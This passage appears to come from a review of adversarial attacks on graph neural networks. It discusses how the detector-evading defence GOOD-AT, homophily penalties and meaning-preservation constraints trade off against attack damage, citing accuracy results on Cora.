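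Attackers give up more damage when they have to evade learned detectors. Li, Chen and colleagues built GOOD-AT, a defence that trains several detectors to recognise links added by PGD and deletes any link that one flags. They then let the attacker see the detectors and discard every edit that would be flagged. With a 15% budget on Cora, ordinary PGD reduced an undefended GCN's accuracy to 66.4%. The edits that passed the detectors reduced GOOD-AT's accuracy only to 76.5%, about as much damage as ordinary PGD did to the undefended GCN with a 5% budget.

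Edits that pass GOOD-AT's detectors reach a plain GCN, so the comparison mostly reflects how harmful the undetected edits are. But discarding flagged edits is a simple way to evade a detector, and a better search might find more harmful edits that also go undetected. Li, Chen and colleagues state their trade-off for an ideal detector and acknowledge that they have not proved it. Their own detectors and LEO only approximate an ideal detector.

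Stealth can even increase damage when the victim model's defence relies on the trace that the attacker hides. Chen, Yang and colleagues added a homophily penalty to injection attacks, which made them far more damaging to models that prune dissimilar links. They also warn that a poorly defined stealth rule leaves attackers shortcuts, particularly in poisoning. Metattack uses such a shortcut when it concentrates its changes on the training set, which a global budget permits.

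### What preserving meaning costs

AHSG did the most damage in the tests by Yuan and colleagues and also preserved the most meaning on synthetic graphs. An attack can therefore preserve more meaning than its rivals and still do more damage. Because the rival attacks search differently, however, this result does not rule out that preserving meaning limits the damage an attack can do.

Campi and colleagues attacked models that count small patterns in graphs, both with and without requiring the true count to stay the same. Their attacks on I²-GNN were less successful with this requirement.

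For node classification, how much an attacker gives up by preserving meaning also depends on what counts as damage. If researchers score every changed prediction as an error, an attacker who avoids edits that change a node's true class does less measured damage. If they count only errors on nodes that keep their true class, such edits gain the attacker nothing at the nodes whose class they change, so the attacker gives up much less by avoiding them.

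The claim that preserving meaning also increases stealth is the least tested of the three. It is not true of every attack, as the example of papers P and R showed. Spreading edits out might help with both preservation and stealth, because a node that gains one false link is less likely to change class than a node that gains five, and the training set no longer stands out. But BBGA has not been tested with a reference classifier, and AHSG has not been tested against detection.
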